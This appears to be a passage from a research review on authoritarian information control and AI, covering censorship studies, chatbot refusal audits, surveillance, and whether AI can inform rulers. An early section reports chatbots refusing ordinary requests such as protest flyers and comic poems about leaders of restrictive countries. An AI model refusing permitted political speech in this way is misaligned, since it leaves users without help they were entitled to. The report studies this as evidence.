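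One Chinese model in the sample probably can't account for the gap. If only one of the ten was DeepSeek's, and it refused every request about the restrictive countries, the other nine would still have refused about 27% of them:

(10 × 34% − 100%) / 9 ≈ 27%

Their refusal rate for the permissive countries was at most 16%. The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also refused more often when a request was set in China, which suggests that the country itself causes the difference.

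That still doesn't show that any government asked for the refusals. A model may refuse because somebody could go to prison for handing out the flyer. When the models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited legal risk or danger, not admiration for the government. Legal risk explains refusing a protest flyer better than it explains refusing a comic poem that an Australian wants to send to a friend. Models may also have learned from the many articles about Thailand's law that the subject is off limits, or developers' own rules about obeying local law may have made them cautious. The Board says it can't tell which of these causes led to the refusals.

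The models' own explanations are inconclusive. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote the flyer about Trump or King Charles without mentioning it.

A refusal to write a flyer can harm shared knowledge indirectly, even though it doesn't give anyone a false belief. People who have left a repressive country can publish what those still living there can't. If an AI tool helps them less than it helps other critics, there could be less independent text about that country for people to read and for the next generation of models to learn from.

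### Pressure from elected governments

Democracies also try to influence what models say. A July 2025 US executive order on "woke AI" told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A developer that rejects these terms can still sell the same model to everyone else, though few companies would want to lose the government as a customer.

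A year later, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. The statement goes further than the purchasing order because it is about AI companies in general. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the Commission's concern speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board documented.

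The stated aim is reasonable, since few people would defend secretly slanting factual answers, but deciding what counts as a distortion is hard. If officials treated an accurate but unwelcome answer about climate change or an election as ideology, a company might soften the answer to avoid an investigation. Finnveden's warning that a law against AI falsehoods could become a political weapon applies here.

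Other governments have used milder methods. Estonia's government-sponsored language institute published a test that ranks models by how well they avoid taking positions on subjects Russia uses in its propaganda (Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026)). The ranking doesn't force anyone to change a model, but depending on how the institute scores answers, a model might lose points for a true statement that suits Russia.

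Pan and Xu define censorship as restrictions that companies apply because a government compels them, and an elected government could impose those too. China differs mainly in how much else its government controls. If Washington pressed American AI companies to have their chatbots say a town's contaminated water was safe, a company could sue, a newspaper could print the lab results, and a resident could ask a French or Chinese model. China's government approves the country's chatbots, blocks many foreign sites and controls the newspapers, so people there have far fewer ways to check or challenge a false answer.

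On the other hand, pressure from the US government could reach more people, because ChatGPT and its American rivals have users all over the world. If the government made a few companies change their models, the change would affect many people who can't vote in American elections.

### How much crosses the border

Authoritarian information control already influences models built abroad, but the effect is usually weaker because the official line is only one influence among many. Users can also ask in another language or try a competitor. Chatbots can also help accurate information cross language barriers. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about cases in which the only refutation of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it and explained it in English.

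Dilution works least well for people who speak only a language confined to one unfree country. A Turkmen exile in Germany who reads German can compare the answers in both languages, but a relative who reads only Turkmen can't. Neither can someone inside Turkmenistan who reads only Turkmen and gets around the government's blocks to use a foreign chatbot. Forethought thinks what people in other countries say helps limit how far a society's knowledge can decline. A foreign chatbot is a weaker check on that decline if it learned the local language largely from local media.

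Liu and colleagues point out that exported models can carry more of the original restrictions, even into products that foreign companies build on them. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time to debunk false claims that favoured China, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots mostly failed by declining to answer, which leaves users without a correction but doesn't tell them anything false. Users outside China can get an answer elsewhere.

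Developers could search their training text for passages copied from state media, as Waight and colleagues did, instead of relying on lists of official websites. They could also have a model draw on sources in several languages, regardless of the user's language. Only translating every question into English first would remove the difference between languages, but not any slant that the English answers share.

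Dilution also works less well when developers can get less independent text. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from FDD, an American think tank that campaigns for tougher policies towards authoritarian states, notes that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge readers or block AI companies' software, while state media from China, Russia, Turkey and Qatar are free. If 60 of the 80 independent documents about the town's water went behind a paywall, the official share of the documents available to a model would rise from 20% to 50% without the government publishing or deleting anything.

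## What state-controlled AI would do to citizens and to rulers

Some governments block independent reporting that is free to read. In 2015 the Chinese edition of The New York Times had no paywall, but students in Beijing couldn't open it from an ordinary connection because of the Great Firewall, a system that blocks many foreign websites in China. Two economists, Yuyu Chen and David Yang, gave some of those students a way around it to see what they would read and whether that would change their beliefs.

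### What Beijing students did with an open internet

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) describes an experiment with 1,800 university students. (*Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, SCCEI's summary of the version published in 2019, puts the number at about 1,400.) A randomly chosen group got 18 months' free use of a tool for getting past the Firewall. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

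For the first four months, the researchers also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news. They sent newsletters describing blocked sites, then ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 each for answers students could find on the front page of the Times's Chinese edition. To test whether encouragement had an effect by itself, they gave the same material to some students without the tool, and it made almost no difference.

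Access alone had very little effect. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites.

Students who had both the tool and the encouragement went from almost no time on the Times's Chinese site to 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI, while the newspaper's American subscribers average 12.9 minutes on its website. They kept reading foreign news after the quizzes ended. When the free access ran out, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep it.

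What the students read changed their views. Their awareness of protests such as Hong Kong's in 2014 was 42.4% higher than that of students without access, and their trust in China's government was 21.3% lower. They also rated the country's economic performance 1.25 points lower on a ten-point scale and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Knowing that a protest took place made their beliefs more accurate. Their lower trust may be well founded, but there is no correct level of trust to check it against.

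Fear doesn't seem to explain why students given access but no encouragement read so little. They knew the service logged their browsing, though not under their names, and many used it to view pornography anyway. Reading banned political news might feel more dangerous, so better evidence against fear is that encouraged students kept reading without being paid. Chen and Yang conclude that most students had underestimated the value of the blocked sites.

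That makes them easy to censor. Chen and Yang cite research by Molly Roberts, the political scientist who wrote *Censored*, on how China's government uses friction, such as slow connections, to restrict sensitive information. A small inconvenience is enough to stop people who aren't very interested. The government aims its controls mostly at publishers and platforms, so ordinary citizens rarely run into an explicit ban. Heavier censorship can backfire. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, people got tools to bypass the block, then used them to look at Twitter for the first time.

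News also spread slowly from the students who read it. If one student in a dormitory room read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Suppose 100 students live in rooms of four, and five of them, all in different rooms, read about an event. They have 15 roommates, so about two more students find out:

15 × 0.127 ≈ 1.9

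People who read uncensored news tend to cluster, which leaves fewer people for them to tell. In Chen and Yang's simulation, censorship survived even when many more students got access to such news, but broke down when all of them got both access and encouragement to read it. David Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

### When the censor is a helpful assistant

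A chatbot can tell people things they didn't know to look for. If a parent asks why a child is tired and irritable, a good assistant mentions lead as a possible cause and brings up the water utility's latest test results. The parent doesn't need to follow news about the water to learn about them. An uncensored assistant might therefore inform people where free access to websites failed to.

*Digital freedom* (2026), an opinion piece from the Genetic Literacy Project, predicts that American AI models running in China would undermine the Chinese Communist Party by giving every user a personal tutor in open inquiry. It argues that the Firewall worked by controlling channels such as websites and search results, whereas a chatbot influences people through private conversations.

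But a conversation with a chatbot passes through the provider's computers, and a government can control the provider. Roberts made roughly this point to the China scholar Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Like Matthews, she compared today's few leading models to network television. China can block ChatGPT and control the models that replace it. People with technical skills will find other models, but most people will use something like DeepSeek. She wasn't sure that information would stay so centralised.

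Censorship also reaches private messages. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a case from September 2025, after microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message disappeared from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it.

A state-approved assistant would make the official line easier to get than the alternatives, even if the government did nothing to slow access to other sources. The assistant answers at once, while checking its answer against a foreign source takes a tool, effort and motivation. The social network Weibo has already built DeepSeek into its search, and on certain topics it gives users the official account, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

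Blocking a page can also draw attention to it. When some of the Beijing students realised in April 2016 that the Firewall had blocked The Economist, they spent significantly more time reading it. A parent whose assistant suggests poor sleep and anaemia but leaves out lead sees no sign that anything is missing. This is an inference from an experiment on websites, and people might trust a chatbot that is helpful about everything else more than a state newspaper, or trust it less if they notice a few odd omissions.

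Readers can correct for a slant they know about, but they can't do this when a subject is never mentioned. If residents know that a water utility always reports half the true lead level, they can double its figure. Truex studied how Chinese readers treat the party newspaper *People's Daily*, and thinks they learn from it even though they understand that it is propaganda.

Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the audit of Chinese chatbots' political answers, told Truex she worries less than others about persuasion, because people get information from many sources and have limited attention. The small effect of hidden persuasion in the eight-week American trial fits that view. She worries more that a few models could come to supply most of what people know. A state chatbot would probably achieve more by leaving facts out than by trying to persuade people to be loyal.

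Pan also sees open-weight models as a way out, since users can retrain them to loosen the political restrictions. The Beijing experiment suggests that few would. Half the students didn't use a free tool that took a minute to install, and retraining a model is much harder. One skilled person could retrain a model for many others, but those people would still have to want to use it.

### Opinions that people keep to themselves

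People under a repressive government also misjudge one another because they publicly support what they privately dislike, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that this show of loyalty can hide a great deal of discontent.

This can change suddenly. Suppose ten households on a street all know that the water is bad. The first will complain whatever the others do. The second and third will each complain once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on, up to the tenth, which waits for nine. Only the first complains, so the households seem content. Now suppose the second becomes a little braver and needs only one other household to complain first. It joins the first, which is enough for the third, then the fourth, and soon all ten are complaining, even though nobody's opinion of the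 water has changed.

If the ten households each ask a chatbot about the water in private, they may all learn the truth without knowing that their neighbours have learned it too. A state could also have the chatbot tell each household that most residents are satisfied, a false claim that is very hard for an individual to check. But Roberts suggests that AI could do some of the work of the independent organisations China has suppressed, such as searching government documents for evidence of corruption. That depends on having a model that will help, and Chinese models refuse most requests for help with political activity in China.

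### Why frightened people leave rulers ignorant

When people keep quiet in public, the government also misjudges what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. A dictator can frighten people into showing support, but the more they fear him, the less he can tell from their support whether they would desert him in a crisis. Wintrobe thought dictators therefore also buy loyalty, by paying key supporters more than they could earn elsewhere.

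Frightened people also hide plain facts from rulers, such as the size of a harvest. China's famine of 1959–1961 is the deadliest example. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise quickly, local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes but its officials report 200. If the state takes 30% of the reported harvest, it removes 60 tonnes and leaves the village with 40, when an honest report would have left it 70.

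In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him and purged people with similar views, which gave officials another reason to hide shortages. Most estimates of the famine's death toll are between 15 million and 45 million. Historians disagree about how much Mao knew and when, so false reports explain only part of the disaster.

Autocracies have continued to inflate their figures since Mao. The economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with the brightness of their lights at night, which satellites record and governments can't easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and he estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy whose economy grew 3% a year would report about 4%, and after 20 years its economy would look about 22% larger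 than it was. This estimate covers only published figures, and rulers may have more accurate ones in private.

Authoritarian governments try to find out more than they let the public know. Farrell (2023) points out in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that authoritarian regimes quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems. Chen and Yang cite research arguing that China leaves some criticism on social media so that the central government can learn about discontent and deal with it.

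These methods may work less well as a regime hardens. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a mathematical model in which repression lowers the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He then cares more about having loyal subordinates than competent ones, which makes a disastrous decision more likely. The dictator in the model ends up in an "informational bubble" even though he is rational throughout and needn't believe any propaganda.

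### Using AI to go around officials

Shulman suggested in his 80,000 Hours interview that AI might let a ruler rely less on frightened subordinates. Roberts said that a government could have a machine produce information that it now gets from people with their own interests. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a bolder forecast that concentrating information in one place, a handicap for dictatorships in the twentieth century, could become their "decisive advantage" in the twenty-first. Farrell quotes this forecast in order to attack it.

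Whether this works depends on where the data comes from. Suppose ten counties each report a harvest of 130 tonnes. Five of them harvested 100 tonnes and exaggerated by 30%, and the other five harvested 65 and doubled the figure. An AI system that has learned how much counties exaggerate on average can correct the total by estimating 82.5 tonnes for each county. But because the ten reports are identical, even a more intelligent system couldn't tell from them which five counties are about to run short of food. A satellite photograph of the fields would show which ones had poor harvests. Similarly, a sensor in the town's water pipes that reported directly to the capital would detect lead.

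AI can help a ruler a great deal when instruments collect the data, as with crops, traffic, electricity and pollution. It helps less when the data comes from people who can expect to be punished for what it contains.

Officials can also corrupt an automated system. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a green, yellow or red health code on people's phones determined whether they could travel in China. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to protest about their missing savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their codes red. Anyone in Beijing who read the health data would have mistaken these angry depositors for possible infections.

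Xi presented China's campaign against rural poverty as a success for big data and AI. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) recounts that some officials met their targets by moving poor people from their rural homes into city apartments, where they later fell back into poverty. The figures could be correct when reported and still mislead the people who relied on them. Technology hadn't guaranteed honest reporting in Wuhan either, where officials held back news of COVID-19 although China had built an online system for reporting diseases.

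Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such manipulation to continue as AI improves. Local officials have reason to suppress alerts if leaders demand stability, and to inflate them if leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software may also exaggerate its reliability, and a number from a computer can look more trustworthy than the same number from an official.

Chatbots could give rulers a new source of information by showing them what people ask in private. A thousand questions about lead from one town would be a useful warning, even if nobody there dared to complain. The Beijing students' browsing suggests that people reveal a lot to a service they believe is anonymous. But Chinese providers have to report users who break the law, and once people hear of someone getting into trouble over a question, they will stop asking. A government could keep this source reliable only by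 not using it to punish people.

### When AI learns from fearful people

Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect AI to make rulers' information worse. Machine learning systems improve by comparing their guesses with what happens. In an authoritarian state, the leader's ideology influences what officials ask a system to find and how they interpret the result, so its output is likely to confirm what the leader already thinks. Democracies have biased systems too, but voters, courts and journalists can challenge them.

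One of their examples is a system that learns to identify dissidents from arrest records. Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the police have always distrusted the first and made three-quarters of their arrests there. The system sends three-quarters of the officers to the first district, so three-quarters of the next arrests happen there too, and the new records appear to confirm its prediction. Nothing in the data would show that the districts have equally many dissidents.

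Farrell later admitted that the essay's claims were plausible arguments that he and his co-authors hadn't tested. He thought the political scientist Eddie Yang (not David Yang, of the Beijing experiment) had since supplied evidence for a similar idea. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which people who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so AI trained on their words learns less about their views. An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

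According to Farrell, Yang started with 10 million Weibo posts and obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. He used these to approximate the methods of real censors and examine how well AI learns to recognise sensitive posts. The AI was less accurate the more censorship and repression there had been beforehand, and its accuracy fell further during political crises, when people start saying things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more Chinese social media posts to the training data barely helped.

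Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose 1% of people are angry about a policy, but only one in twenty of them dares to post about it. If a million people each write one post, 500 of the posts will be angry instead of 10,000. Collecting ten million posts raises the number to 5,000, but they all still come from people who are unusually bold or who hide their meaning in puns. When a crisis comes and the rest of the angry people speak up, they will write in ways that are rare in the system's data.

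Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which is outside the Firewall, so free discussion abroad can make censorship at home more effective. Law is more skeptical, because people inside China use slang and coded references that rarely appear on foreign platforms, and he says studies have found that outside data doesn't make up for the bias. Both could be right if foreign posts offset only part of the bias. Law suggests that Chinese people who write on Western platforms should avoid coded language, so that censors have less of it to learn from.

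Yang's experiment is good evidence that repression can blind an AI system, but it tested a censorship system, and advising a ruler is a different task. His early results also date from 2023. Current language models are trained on text from all over the world, and Qwen3 still held many of the facts it had been trained to suppress. A government that wanted a frank adviser could start from such a model, remove the restrictions and keep the result for itself.

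Such an adviser would have information about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but much less about what people in a particular Chinese province think this month, because few of them have written down their views honestly. A government that insisted on approved sources would get a worse adviser. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, has more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia.

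### Fewer protests and less information

AI can strengthen a regime without making it better informed. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI-tocracy* that autocracy and AI innovation can support each other, because the technology helps the autocrat keep power and the autocrat's purchases pay for innovation that has other uses. Using data on Chinese AI companies, government contracts and local unrest, they report that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

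This is better evidence on stability than any forecast, because it measures what governments bought and what happened next. But it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, since people may protest less because they fear the cameras, without changing their minds.

Rulers may even end up knowing less, because protests are also a way for them to learn about problems. Suppose ten towns have lead in their water, and residents in eight of them would march about it. If cameras deter six of the marches, officials in the capital will hear from only two towns. A minister who judges the water supply by the number of protests will conclude that it has improved.

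Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can identify future opponents in a whole population, because there are so few of them. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people:

1% × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in a thousand flagged people is then a threat. The government can ignore the alerts, or pursue them and give thousands of people a grievance. Better models will reduce false alarms, though people also change their behaviour to avoid detection.

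Their argument doesn't contradict *AI-tocracy*, because they accept that AI is good at recognising people the state already has on file, which is mostly what facial recognition does. But facial recognition isn't always enough to control people. In Iran, street cameras meant to detect women without a headscarf did not stop women from going without one, or prevent the huge protests of January 2026, which the government put down with live ammunition.

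### How close anyone is to a loyalty test

Shulman's loyalty index requires telling believers from people who pretend to believe, which is harder than recognising a face. In 2022, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a Chinese research institute, appeared to say that it could do this. Its video, posted on Weibo for the Communist Party's anniversary on 1 July, presented the project as "artificial intelligence empowering party-building", according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party*.

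The post itself is well documented. The institute deleted it, but a text summary survived on the Internet Archive. The Independent's *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people’s loyalty* quotes the institute calling the device "a kind of smart ideology". Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge ‘Loyalty’ of Party Members*, which relies on a report in The Times of London, says the researchers monitored 43 party members on their own team and the post came down after a public outcry.

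The evidence that the device could measure loyalty is far weaker. It comes from the institute's own publicity, and the claim was narrower than most headlines suggested. Biometric Update's *China develops face biometrics, AI tool to test Party member loyalty* describes a system that read facial expressions and brain waves to judge whether a person was paying attention to "thought and political education". Such a test would misjudge loyal members who were bored and disloyal ones who were alert.

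A trial on 43 colleagues couldn't have settled the matter anyway. If one in ten privately doubted the party line, the group contained about four doubters. Suppose the device had caught all four. A device that catches only 47% of doubters would still manage that one time in twenty:

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

The researchers would also have needed to know who the four were. A developer can train a system to recognise faces because somebody can check the names. Nobody has a reliable list of officials who secretly doubt the party, and those officials have strong reasons to hide their doubts. A system trained on officials with good records would learn to recognise good records, which careful liars imitate.

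A regime might accept a poor test, however. Doubters are probably much more common among officials than dangerous dissidents are in the general population, so false alarms are less of a problem. If 100 of 1,000 officials are doubters and a test classifies 90% of each group correctly, it flags 90 doubters and 90 believers. Pan has argued that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid missing a real threat. A party with plenty of applicants could pass over all 180, but it would still need a way to learn how accurate the test was.

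### Which version of the scenario fits the evidence

The evidence best fits the version of the authoritarian scenario, out of the three, in which a state misleads its citizens and loses good information itself as a side effect. Chen and Yang found that censorship keeps young, educated people from knowing important facts, even when they could easily get around it. The famine, the red health codes and Yang's experiment all show fear or ambition distorting the information that reaches rulers, which can happen even when rulers don't believe the propaganda. Most of this evidence comes from China, though, and much of it from before people used chatbots.

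It is already plausible that rulers could have their own AI that is accurate about anything instruments can measure or foreigners have written about freely. That AI is much less likely to be accurate about public opinion and the conduct of officials, which matter most to a ruler's survival, so a revolt could still take the government by surprise.

The argument that rulers would sincerely believe their own propaganda is the weakest so far, at least where it depends on a loyalty index, because nobody has shown that they can measure sincere belief. The rivalry Shulman imagines among Iran's clerics doesn't depend on measuring it.
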